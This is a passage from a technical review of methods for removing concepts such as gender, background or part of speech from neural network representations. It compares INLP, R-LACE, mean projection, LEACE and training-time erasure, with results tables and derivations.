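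The number of penalised layers does not explain the pattern, since layers 4, 7, 10 and 13 gave 90.6% while layers 1, 2, 9 and 12 gave 47.0%. However, the rule is less exact than it looks, because the paper's appendix leaves layer 11 off the list. By the appendix's list, the best combination (1, 7, 8, 11 and 13) includes only three of the listed layers, one fewer than Klochkov and colleagues recommend.

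They also replaced the concept examples with letters, some with stripes at random angles and some without. M7's training data then included no digits without stripes, but its test accuracy fell by only about three percentage points. This is good evidence that a concept direction learned from one kind of image can carry over to another, at least for simple images.

### Results on spurious correlations

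The next test used four datasets with spurious correlations. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, Deep Concept Removal and group DRO. Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the worst group's loss and needs group labels for the training data.

| Dataset | Concept | Ordinary | Deep Concept Removal | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Gender | 79.7% | 83.9% | 86.9% |
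| Waterbirds | Background | 85.5% | 68.2% | 87.1% |
| Coloured digits | Colour | 0.2% | 57.4% | 72.7% |
| Striped digits | Stripes | 93.0% | 96.5% | 96.0% |

In CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, the task was to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men. The concept examples were men and women with brown hair, so that the gender direction would not also pick up hair colour. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) likewise advises that the examples for a concept direction should usually come from one class, because otherwise the direction will mix the concept with the task.

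The gain on coloured digits is large but unreliable, with a standard deviation of 16.8 points over five runs. A quarter of that dataset's labels are deliberately wrong, so even a classifier that uses only the digit's shape should score around 75%.

On Waterbirds the method did 17 points worse than ordinary training, even though the concept examples came from a validation set in which bird type and background are uncorrelated. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that their method removes high-level features better than low-level ones, which are "deeply ingrained in the representations". They point to the digits, where the method worked better on stripes than on colour. Kim and colleagues' finding that colour is readable at every layer fits this explanation.

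This can only be part of the answer, because if the background were merely hard to remove, accuracy should have stayed close to that of ordinary training. Removal may also have damaged the features that identify the birds. Or the comparison may be unfair, because the 85.5% comes from a different paper. Ordinary training scored much lower in the Waterbirds experiments described earlier, so the baseline depends heavily on the training settings. Either way, 68.2% is well below the 92.9% from refitting only the final layer.

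Deep Concept Removal has an advantage over group DRO when a group is missing from the training data, because group DRO has no examples of that group to weight. Klochkov and colleagues removed every blond man from the CelebA training set, keeping some for validation. On blond men in the test set, ResNet-50 scored 80.3% with concept removal and 76.8% without it, while the smaller ResNet-18 scored 81.1% with it and 73.3% without it. The standard deviations were between 4 and 8.5 points, so the gains are uncertain.

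In another experiment, they trained a classifier to tell photographs of professors from photographs of primary school teachers. With ordinary training, gender was the most influential of the three concepts they measured. With gender removed, linear probes on the last layer predicted gender no better than chance, while their accuracy for youth and glasses fell only slightly. A nonlinear attacker might still recover gender.

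For fairness within a fixed population, Klochkov and colleagues replaced the curated concept examples with a sample of the population, with its correlations intact, and penalised only the last layer. Their classifier for the CelebA label "attractive" had an equalised-odds gap of 7.3 points and 70.9% accuracy, compared with 14.8 points and 74.6% for a competing method. For "big nose", the competing method was slightly better on both measures.

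### Finding the concept automatically

Deep Concept Removal requires knowing which concept is causing trouble. Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, search for it in a bank of 224 concepts, such as "bed", "bamboo" and "stripes". For each concept, they generate 200 pictures with a text-to-image model and use them to compute a concept activation vector.

Suppose many of the cats in a training set are lying on beds. The method works as follows:

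1. It clusters the training images within each class, which might separate indoor cats from outdoor cats, and combines clusters from different classes into several "environments".
2. For each environment, it computes how training on those images alone would change the final layer, and how far that change points along each concept's vector.
3. It scores each concept by how much this quantity varies between environments. The shape of a cat should help everywhere, but a bed helps only in some environments, so "bed" gets a high score.
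4. It blends pictures of beds into images from the other classes, such as dogs, and keeps their labels. A bed then no longer indicates a cat.

The network trains on the blended images, and the scores are recomputed every epoch. This method rebalances the data rather than removing a concept, because it erases nothing from h and uses the vectors only to help choose which images to add.

On MetaShift, a set of pictures of cats and dogs in different surroundings, worst-group accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.5%, compared with 66.0% for group DRO. On Waterbirds it rose from 63.7% to 88.7%, slightly below group DRO's 90.6%. Wu and colleagues also gave extra weight to the rare groups on Waterbirds, which required group labels. Blending in randomly chosen concept pictures gave 85.9% there, so finding the right concepts added less than three points. Finding the right concepts mattered more on MetaShift,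 where random pictures gave 64.5% and the full method 72.6% in the same comparison.

The method had its widest lead over competing methods on photographs of skin lesions with up to seven misleading features, such as rulers and ink marks. The test data reversed the correlations between these features and the labels. The area under the ROC curve rose from 36.4% to 55.1%, compared with 45.5% for the best competitor. Guessing gives 50%, so the classifier was no longer systematically misled but was still barely better than guessing.

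Changing the training images worked better on Waterbirds than penalising the representation, although the use of group labels makes the comparison uneven. Delzer and Bender similarly found that the most consistent of five correction methods was one that adds altered images to the training data.

### Concept directions in language models

Later work on language models also learns a direction from a small set of examples and uses it while training on other data. It usually computes the direction differently, by subtracting the average activations of one set of examples from those of the other. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, found that this method can match a concept's effect on activations more closely than training a probe does. They added artefacts such as a timestamp to images, measured how the activations changed, and compared that change with several kinds of concept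 vector. A vector proportional to the difference between the averages had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the true change, while vectors from trained probes stayed below 0.6. A probe is trained to find the direction that best separates two groups, and in noisy data this may not be the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

Some image researchers also added the unwanted direction during training instead of removing it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced a method that fine-tunes a network while giving every image the artefact's typical activation along v. The artefact then no longer distinguishes the classes, so the later layers learn to ignore it. Delzer and Bender explain that the layers before the intervention must stay frozen, because otherwise the network can move the concept to a new direction. Deep Concept Removal can train those layers because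 it keeps updating v.

Preventative steering does something similar in language models. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) takes the difference between average activations for, for example, "evil" and "not evil" answers, adds it at one layer during fine-tuning, and removes it afterwards. Unlike the image method, this adds the same amount to every example, so examples still differ along that direction. The earlier layers also keep training.

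The choice of layer is harder to carry over to language models. Grant and colleagues steer at layer 20 of a Qwen model in their main experiments, and *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) likewise uses one layer for each model and trait. The rule about contractions does not help choose that layer, because the main vector that passes through a standard language model has the same width at every layer. Klochkov and colleagues left language models and vision transformers to future research, and acknowledged that their method does not scale well to larger networks.

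## Removing a concept by linear projection

Linear projection deletes directions from the vectors an encoder produces without changing the encoder, whereas adversarial training and Deep Concept Removal both change it. The operation is so simple that researchers can prove what information a linear probe can no longer recover from the vectors.

The idea began with word vectors. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues deleted hand-picked gender directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Much of the gender information survived, so later methods learn the directions from labelled examples.

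### Iterative nullspace projection

A linear probe for a binary concept computes w · h + b and predicts z from the sign of the result. The vectors with w · h = 0 form the nullspace of w. INLP, the method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out*, works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict z from h. This gives a direction w.
2. Replace every h with the nearest vector in the nullspace, h − (w · h / w · w) w. In matrix form this is Ph, with P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw). The probe now gives the same output, b, for every example.
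3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors, project again, and repeat until no new probe beats always giving the more common answer.
4. Multiply the matrices from all n rounds into one, P = Pₙ … P₂P₁.
5. Freeze the encoder, apply P to its output, and retrain the final layer to predict y. The old final layer may have relied on directions that P deletes.

Each new w is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, because gradient descent that starts from zero builds w as a weighted sum of the training vectors. After a projection, those vectors all lie in the nullspaces of the earlier w's. The product P is therefore also a projection, and each round removes one dimension.

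For fairness, Ravfogel and colleagues modified the method in their classification experiments, training each round's probe on examples from a single, randomly chosen class of y. They did this because a probe that fails to predict gender across all the biographies may still predict it among the nurses alone.

### Why one round is not enough

A concept can survive after the best probe's direction is removed, and *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows why with a tiny dataset. Each vector h has two entries. The first, h₁, is +1 or −1 at random. The concept z is also +1 or −1, independently of h₁, and the second entry is h₂ = h₁ + z. The four equally likely vectors are then (1, 2) and (−1, 0) for z = +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) for z = −1.

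A probe that computes h₂ − h₁ recovers z perfectly, so w = (−1, 1). The entry h₁ contains no information about z, but subtracting it cancels the noise in h₂. Projecting out w replaces both entries with their average, which is 1.5 or −0.5 when z = +1, and 0.5 or −1.5 when z = −1. A new probe that answers "+1" for anything above −1 is right in three of the four cases.

A second round of INLP deletes the remaining direction. This removes z, but also everything else, including h₁, which had nothing to do with z.

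### What INLP achieved

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on GloVe, a set of vectors for single words. They took the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" on the line between "he" and "she", the 7,500 furthest towards "she", and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear probe distinguished the male words from the female ones with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions it removes, reduced the probe's accuracy to 54.4%. Removing ten hand-picked directions, each the difference between a pair of words such as "woman" and "man", left it at 80.7%.

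They next predicted the sentiment of tweets, with race as the concept to remove. A fixed encoder already trained on emojis fed a small network, and they applied INLP to that network's hidden layer. They varied the share of happy tweets written in African American English from 50% to 80%, and the share of sad tweets from 50% to 20%. The table gives the recognition gap (the difference in true-positive rate) in percentage points.

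| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy, before and after INLP | Recognition gap, before and after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76%, 75% | 19, 16 |
| 60% | 78%, 74% | 29, 22 |
| 70% | 81%, 66% | 38, 24 |
| 80% | 84%, 67% | 45, 15 |

The gap shrank in every row, and most where it had been largest. But accuracy in the last two rows fell to 66% and 67%. Without INLP, accuracy rises with the correlation between race and sentiment, presumably because the test tweets have the same correlation and race helps the classifier. Removing race should therefore return accuracy to about 75%, its level on balanced data. Accuracy fell well below that, so INLP probably removed information about sentiment as well.

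In the 80% setting, accuracy barely changed during the first 180 rounds, while the gap narrowed a great deal. Both fell faster after that, so a developer can keep more accuracy by stopping early.

They predicted each person's profession from one of three representations of the biography: word counts, averaged word vectors (FastText), or the last layer of BERT without fine-tuning. The overall gap is the root mean square of the gaps between men and women in each of the 28 professions.

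| Representation | Rounds | Accuracy, before and after INLP | Recognition gap, before and after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2%, 80.1% | 20.3, 12.4 |
| Averaged word vectors | 150 | 78.1%, 73.0% | 18.4, 8.9 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9%, 75.2% | 18.4, 9.5 |

INLP roughly halved the gap for the two dense representations, but accuracy fell by five to six points. The gap also became less correlated with a profession's share of women. With averaged word vectors, that correlation fell from 0.896 to 0.425. De-Arteaga and colleagues had reduced the correlation only to 0.71 by deleting names and pronouns from the text, which INLP left in.

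Three hundred rounds remove a lot, however, since a BERT vector has only 768 dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues attributed the number to gender being spread over "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". The example with four vectors suggests that INLP may instead need many directions because it picks poor ones.

### Choosing the projection through a game

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, tested this by choosing the projection according to how badly the next probe would do. Their method, R-LACE, looks for the solution of a game between a probe with weights θ and a projection P that may delete only k dimensions:

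min_θ max_P Σₙ ℓ(zₙ, θ · Phₙ),

where ℓ is the probe's loss on one example. Training with an adversary has the same structure, except that there the opponent of the probe is a whole encoder, which can hide information by rearranging it. A projection can only delete.

If the loss is squared error, the game has an exact solution with k = 1. The direction to delete is

c = Cov(h, z),

the vector whose entries are the covariances between each entry of h and the concept. After that, the best linear prediction of z is simply its average. The first direction that INLP deletes under the same loss is Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of h. The two usually differ. In the example c points along (0, 1), because h₂ varies with z and h₁ does not, while Σ⁻¹c is (−1, 1). This proves that INLP can delete more dimensions than necessary.

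For logistic regression, the usual probe for a binary concept, they found no exact solution because projections do not form a convex set. The average of two projections is generally not a projection, so optimisation cannot move smoothly from one to another. R-LACE instead searches the larger set of all such averages, which are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. It repeatedly takes a gradient step to improve the probe, takes a gradient step on P to worsen the probe, and moves P back into the permitted set.

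On GloVe, deleting one dimension this way reduced a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender to almost 50%, while INLP had not reached chance after deleting 20. So the linear information about gender fit in a single direction, contrary to the earlier conclusion.

The result was the same on the biographies. The next table compares R-LACE with INLP and adversarial fine-tuning by gradient reversal. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

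| BERT model | Gender, new linear probe | Profession | Recognition gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 99.3% | 79.1% | 14.5 |
| Frozen, INLP, 1 dimension | 99.0% | 79.1% | 13.7 |
| Frozen, INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 9.9 |
| Frozen, R-LACE, 1 dimension | 52.5% | 78.9% | 10.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 96.9% | 85.1% | 12.3 |
| Fine-tuned, INLP, 100 dimensions | 53.0% | 85.0% | 11.3 |
| Fine-tuned, R-LACE, 1 dimension | 54.6% | 85.1% | 11.7 |
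| Fine-tuned against a linear adversary | 99.2% | 84.9% | 12.4 |

With the frozen encoder, R-LACE hid gender as effectively as 100 rounds of INLP and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 7.2 for INLP. Adversarial training did not hide gender at all from a new probe, even though the adversary's accuracy at predicting gender was close to chance by the end of training. This was an extreme case of what Elazar and Goldberg had found.

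The rows for the fine-tuned model show that hiding gender from a linear probe may do little for fairness. Both projections took gender from almost fully readable by the probe to almost unreadable, but the gap changed by about one point or less, roughly the variation between runs.

Ravfogel and colleagues also ran R-LACE on the raw pixels of small grey photographs of faces, where the effect is visible. Deleting a single direction stopped linear classifiers from detecting glasses by adding something like sunglasses to every face. A projection applies the same linear map to every photograph, whether or not the person wears glasses, so it can only make the two groups look alike.

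### One projection along the difference of means

For a binary concept, c points along μ₁ − μ₀, the difference between the two groups' average vectors. This direction can be computed without training a probe or solving a game. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed deleting this one direction, a method they call mean projection.

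They attribute INLP's inefficiency to the support vector machine it often uses as a probe. This probe places its boundary to leave the widest margin between the groups, so when the groups can be separated, only the outermost vectors determine w. The many vectors in the interior don't affect w and may stay well separated after the projection. The averages, by contrast, depend on every vector.

In a repeat of the GloVe experiment, one mean projection lowered the accuracy of a linear probe to 50.6%. INLP needed 14 rounds to reach that level, and its standard run has 35. When the neutral words formed a third class, mean projection had to remove two directions and lowered the probe's accuracy to 34.2%, about the same as 12 rounds of INLP.

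Mean projection also disturbed the other information less than INLP did. For 40 random words with three nearest neighbours each, mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours and INLP changed 43.

INLP raised the agreement between the word vectors and human judgements of similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection raised it only to 0.385. INLP's improvement came mostly from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender, though Ravfogel and colleagues had suspected that it arose because the gender they removed was unrelated to what people mean by similarity. Haghighatkhah and colleagues noticed that most of the gain came between rounds 8 and 14, when gender was already nearly unreadable. When they followed one mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, the average score rose to 0.478, with a range that included INLP's 0.489. Even 35 random projections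 alone gave 0.447.

For the biographies, mean projection removed one direction per profession, so 28 directions instead of 100 to 300. The results were close. On BERT vectors, mean projection kept slightly more accuracy (75.2% against 74.7%), but INLP reduced the recognition gap more (by 64% against 52%). On averaged word vectors, mean projection did slightly better on both measures.

A few extreme vectors can pull an average away from where most of a group lies, and the projection then removes the wrong direction. Haghighatkhah and colleagues designed a variant that uses a multidimensional median and proved that it resists such outliers, but the median is too slow to compute for vectors with hundreds of entries.

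### Linear guardedness means zero covariance

Belrose and colleagues proved that some linear probe beats a constant guess if and only if the groups have different average representations. For a binary concept coded 0 or 1, the proof is short in both directions.

Suppose first that the two averages are equal, and take any probe with output w · h + b. Its loss is convex, meaning that the average loss over several outputs is never lower than the loss at the average output. Replacing every output in a group with the group's average output therefore never raises the average loss. The two groups have the same average representation, so they also have the same average output, and the replacement gives a constant output whose loss is no higher than the probe's. Therefore, no probe can have a lower loss than the best constant.

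For the other half, suppose that no probe beats a constant under the log loss. The best constant predicts the probability p = P(z = 1) for everyone. If this is the optimum, a small change to w cannot reduce the loss, so the gradient with respect to w must be zero there:

E[(p − z) h] = −Cov(h, z) = 0.

The covariance is p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), which is zero only if the averages are equal. So linear guardedness, equal averages and zero covariance are the same condition.

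Mean projection meets this condition, so it guards the concept perfectly on the data used to compute the averages. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had observed this in their experiments but had not proved it. INLP approaches the condition only after many rounds.

### The smallest edit: LEACE

LEACE is the map that makes the averages equal with the least change to h. Replacing every vector with zero would also make them equal, but it would erase all the information in h.

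Consider maps of the form r(h) = Ph + b, where P can now be any matrix. Adding a constant does not affect covariance, so Cov(r(h), z) = Pc. The map guards z exactly when Pc = 0. Many matrices satisfy this, and LEACE is the one that minimises the mean squared change, E‖r(h) − h‖². One can find it in three steps:

1. Whiten. Subtract the mean μ from h and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), which gives a vector g whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
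2. Project. The covariance between g and z is Wc. Let u be the vector of length 1 in that direction. All the covariance with z lies along u, so delete the part of g along u.
3. Unwhiten. Multiply by W⁻¹ and add μ back.

The complete map is

r(h) = h − W⁻¹uuᵀW(h − μ).

No smaller edit works, which we can show by rotating g so that its first entry lies along u. Every entry of h is a weighted sum of the entries of g, plus a constant. Only the first entry of g covaries with z, so a guarded output must give that entry zero weight. The other entries are uncorrelated with the first, so changing their weights could not compensate for removing it and would only add error. The best choice is therefore to drop the first entry and leave the other weights unchanged.

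This argument applies to each entry of h separately. LEACE therefore makes the smallest edit no matter how the entries are weighted, and more generally under every squared distance that comes from an inner product.

For a binary concept, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − c · [β · (h − μ)] / (β · c), with β = Σ⁻¹c.

Here β is the direction of the best least-squares probe, which INLP would delete first if its probes were trained with least squares. Like INLP, LEACE uses the probe's direction to measure how much to subtract, but it subtracts that amount along the difference of the means. In the example, β is (−1, 1) and c is (0, 1), so LEACE computes h₂ − h₁ and subtracts it from h₂, which gives (h₁, h₁).

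| Method | (h₁, h₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Best accuracy of a new linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | both entries (h₁ + h₂)/2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 50% |
| Mean projection | (h₁, 0) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (h₁, h₁) | 1 | 50% |

Mean projection sets h₂ to zero, while LEACE replaces it with the best guess that does not depend on z. The condition Pc = 0 fixes only the direction that the projection removes and leaves open which subspace the vectors land in, so LEACE can use a projection that is not orthogonal. Earlier researchers had assumed that the projection should be orthogonal because an orthogonal projection moves each vector to the nearest point of a given subspace.

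LEACE removes one dimension for a binary concept and at most k − 1 for a concept with k values. Fitting it requires only averages and covariances, without gradient descent, and on BERT it ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. Once fitted, it needs no concept labels. If every example's label is available even at deployment, a smaller edit can shift each group as a whole so that its average matches the overall average.

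### What the guarantee covers

The proof applies only to the data used to fit the map, and in a new sample the two averages will differ a little. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a strongly encoded concept, the squared difference between them, measured on whitened vectors, scales with d/n. Here d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of fitting examples, so doubling the examples halves the squared difference. The paper also notes that a logistic probe trained and tested on the fitting data scores exactly at chance by construction, so a developer learns nothing about new data from that check. If the new data come from a different population, even a large n does not guarantee that the averages will be close.

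The guarantee also covers only linear probes scored by a convex loss, such as log loss, so it does not cover accuracy, which is not convex. Suppose h takes four values equally often: (1, 1) and (−1, −1) when z = 1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) when z = 0. Both groups average (0, 0), so z is linearly guarded and LEACE would leave these vectors unchanged. Yet the linear rule "z = 1 if h₁ + h₂ is above 1" is right 75% of the time, misclassifying only (−1, −1). He and colleagues make the same point about ranking measures such as the area under the ROC curve. A nonlinear probe can classify every vector correctly, because the product h₁h₂ is 1 when z = 1 and −1 when z = 0.

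The same four points show that guarding h does not ensure fair decisions. Every linear score has the same average in both groups, but a classifier that accepts everyone with h₁ + h₂ above 1 accepts half of one group and none of the other, which violates demographic parity.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows when predictions can leak a guarded concept. If the task has two classes, predictions cannot leak the concept as long as h is guarded in a stricter sense, against probes whose output takes only two values. With more classes, the protection can fail completely. For example, a linear classifier with four classes can predict which corner a point lies in, and the corner reveals z. This matters for the biographies, which have 28 classes. Ravfogel and colleagues had assumed in earlier work that a linear final layer could not recover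 an erased concept.

### LEACE on the biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the last layer of a frozen BERT model, with gender as the concept to remove and predicting profession as the task. LEACE was the only method that reduced a linear probe's accuracy on gender to chance with a small edit, though R-LACE came close.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Recognition gap |
|---|---|---|
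| Original vectors | 79.3% | 19.8 |
| Erased vectors | 77.3% | 8.4 |
| Erased vectors, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 15.8 |

The paper does not state clearly how the second classifier was made, but it was apparently the original classifier applied to erased vectors without further training. If so, erasure cut the gap by more than half and lowered accuracy by two points. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

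Refitting the final layer then undid about two thirds of the improvement in the gap, even though no linear probe could predict gender from that layer's input vectors better than a constant guess. This is consistent with the theory, because LEACE equalises only the overall average vectors for men and women. The averages can still differ within a profession, and the refitted layer could use those differences.

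For removal during training, the relevant figure is the refitted one, a 20% reduction in the gap for LEACE. On BERT vectors, INLP cut the gap by 48% in its original experiment, and mean projection cut it by 52%. These reductions may be larger because both methods removed gender within each profession. However, the three experiments started from different baselines, and none of the papers compares the methods with and without within-profession removal.

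### Erasing a concept inside a language model

Projection can also be applied in the middle of a network, where collateral damage matters more because every later layer receives the altered vectors. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, measured this damage by repeating the amnesic probing experiments of Elazar and colleagues, which test whether BERT gets worse at predicting words after it loses a grammatical property. INLP deleted between 240 and 779 directions for each property, while mean projection and LEACE deleted between 12 and 45. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

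| Removed | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| By INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| By mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| By LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| As many random directions as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

BERT could hardly predict words after INLP removed grammatical relations, but removing the same number of random directions did even more harm, so this result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The results from LEACE and mean projection are more believable, and suggest that each property matters but none is indispensable. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct grammatical relations back to the vectors, accuracy returned to 96.6% after LEACE but only to 87.1% after INLP, which had evidently destroyed other information too.

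They found that LEACE and mean projection hide the properties about equally well, and they recommend trying mean projection first because it is simpler. They also counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP without mentioning either alternative.

A concept deleted at one layer may return at the next, because later layers can compute it again from the surrounding words. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase it at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing:

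1. Run a large sample of labelled text through the model up to the first layer and fit LEACE to the vectors there.
2. Apply the fitted map to those vectors and pass the result on to the next layer.
3. Fit LEACE to the vectors that arrive at that layer, and continue in the same way to the end of the network.

The order matters because each erasure changes what the later layers receive. Maps fitted on the untouched model may therefore fail to guard the concept when applied together. According to Belrose and colleagues, applying INLP at several layers would damage the model enough to reduce its output to gibberish.

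They scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. They fit the maps on about four million tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them on another four million. The table gives the average number of bits a model needs to predict each byte of text, so lower is better. SAL is an earlier method that deletes the covariance directions by orthogonal projection. For a binary concept, it is the same as mean projection.

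| Intervention | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and that SAL would have exaggerated this reliance. The comparison with SAL is convincing, since both methods prevent linear classifiers from detecting the concept and LEACE did less harm in all seven models tested. The size of the effect is less certain. The scrubbed Pythia models in the table predicted text worse than a rule based only on how often each token occurs. A model that had lost only parts of speech could still have used that rule, so scrubbing must have damaged something else.

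Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can make vectors longer. In some models the lengths grew from layer to layer until the output was no longer a valid number. The fix was to blend the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise rise. The blend still guards the concept, because both matrices send c to zero and so does any weighted average of them.

All these experiments erased the concept after the model had finished training. Belrose and colleagues suggested scrubbing during pretraining or fine-tuning, but did not know whether gradient descent would then cause the model to encode the concept in a nonlinear form that LEACE cannot remove.

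## Erasing a concept while the encoder is still learning

A projection fitted to a finished encoder works on vectors that no longer change. If the encoder keeps training with the projection in place, it can start to encode the concept elsewhere. In experiments from 2026, both a toy network and a pretrained image model moved the concept into a nonlinear form that linear erasure cannot remove.

### What a fixed projection does to the gradient

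Take an encoder with a single layer, h = Wx, and let the classifier receive Ph instead of h. The projection P = I − aaᵀ deletes one direction a, a vector of length 1. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to Ph, the gradient for the weights is

∂L/∂W = Pᵀ g xᵀ.

Multiplying this gradient by aᵀ on the left gives its component along a. Since aᵀPᵀ = (Pa)ᵀ and Pa = 0, that component is zero, so gradient descent never changes what W writes along a. The old encoding of the concept stays there and returns if P is removed, which matters for methods that fine-tune a language model with a projection in place and then remove it. Training still changes W in every other direction, and it encodes the concept there if that lowers the loss.

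Suppose x consists of a task feature t and the concept z, which are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In the training data y = t + z, so the concept helps predict y. W starts as the identity matrix, so h = (t, z), and the classifier adds the two entries. Let P delete the second entry, which changes the prediction from t + z to t. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes the first row of W from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) and does not change the second row. The first entry of h is now t + 0.1z. If the classifier's own weights stay fixed, the weight on z in that entry is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n steps, or 0.65 after ten. Lifting P then gives the prediction t + 1.65z, which depends more on the concept than the original t + z did.

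*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proved the general result for a linear encoder and a linear classifier with weights w. The new encoding grows along Pw, the direction from which the classifier already reads the task features. Its growth is proportional to the covariance between the classifier's errors and the concept. In a well-trained network, that covariance is zero until the projection removes information the classifier was using. The covariance then becomes nonzero, so the regrowth starts at the first step.

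A network can also compensate for the lost concept by relying more on task features that correlate with it. Fel and colleagues calculated that, in a simplified case with a correlation of 0.9, recovery has a fast phase and one that is 19 times slower. At the end of the fast phase, the network has regained about half of its reliance on the concept, but only about 5% of the extra loss remains. A short fine-tuning run could stop there. If the features don't correlate with the concept, stopping early has no benefit.

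The argument needs a small correction for LEACE because its projection is not orthogonal. The update is still perpendicular to c, the direction along which LEACE subtracts. But LEACE uses a second vector, β, to measure how much to subtract, and training can change W's output along β. So when the map is removed, what returns may differ from what was there before.

### Where the argument stops holding

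Much less stays frozen in deeper networks. In a residual network, each block adds its output to a running vector that all later blocks read. Fel and colleagues proved that when P acts on this vector, training leaves the part along a unchanged only in the final weight matrix of the last block before P. But the inputs to that matrix can change, so the same image may still get a different value along a. The gradient also pushes every earlier block to rebuild the concept in the directions P keeps. Blocks after P can write along a again, and in a transformer, attention can bring the concept in from another position.

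The argument also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a very common optimiser, rescales the step for each weight separately, which can give the update a component along a again. Weight decay shrinks every weight at each step, and the loss cannot restore the part along a because that part receives no gradient. With the learning rate of 0.05 and decay of 0.001 used in one of Fel and colleagues' experiments, that part would shrink by about a quarter in 6,000 steps.

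Without a projection to block the gradient, an unused feature can disappear much faster. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained them to stop reporting one feature. When they kept the encoder fixed, restoring one saved number in the output layer raised the area under the ROC curve for detecting that feature from 0.504 to 0.820. When the encoder trained too, the length of the feature's vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0023 without weight decay, and the same repair gave an area of 0.501. Training only the other 15 outputs could also weaken the feature, because all 16 share four dimensions. More flexible probes still found traces of the feature.

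### Refitting the projection as the encoder moves

One remedy is to re-estimate the concept's direction periodically during training. Fel and colleagues tested this on their own version of Waterbirds, in which the background matches the bird type in every training image. They trained all of DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, and estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Instead of erasing this direction, they penalised the classifier for relying on it. When they kept the direction fixed, the encoder still moved the background to a new one. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to about 95%. When they recomputed it only every 5,000 steps, the classifier's reliance on the background grew back between estimates.

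Refitting late can also hurt performance on the task. In the example above, after ten steps h is (t + 0.65z, z), and its covariance with z points along (0.65, 1). Deleting that direction removes z completely, but it also removes part of t, because the directions of t and z are no longer at right angles. The classifier's weight on t falls from 1 to about 0.25.

Fel and colleagues tested what repeated erasure does over thousands of steps. They built a small residual network with one nonlinear block before the projection and one after it. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the concept and 65.2% without it. They refitted the projection at different intervals and measured how much of the concept's variance a probe could explain.

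| Refit interval | Linear probe, before the next refit | Accuracy just after a new erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | 90% to 93% | about 50% |
| 10 steps or fewer | at most 1.4% | 80% |

With the longer intervals between erasures, the network relearned a linear representation of the concept each time, and the next erasure removed task features along with it. With the shorter intervals, a linear probe could recover almost none of the concept, but the network must still have been using it to reach 80% accuracy. A nonlinear probe explained 99% of the concept's variance.

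The concept had survived as a product. Suppose t and z are each +1 or −1. A ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, then computes

ReLU(t + z) = ½(1 + t + z + tz).

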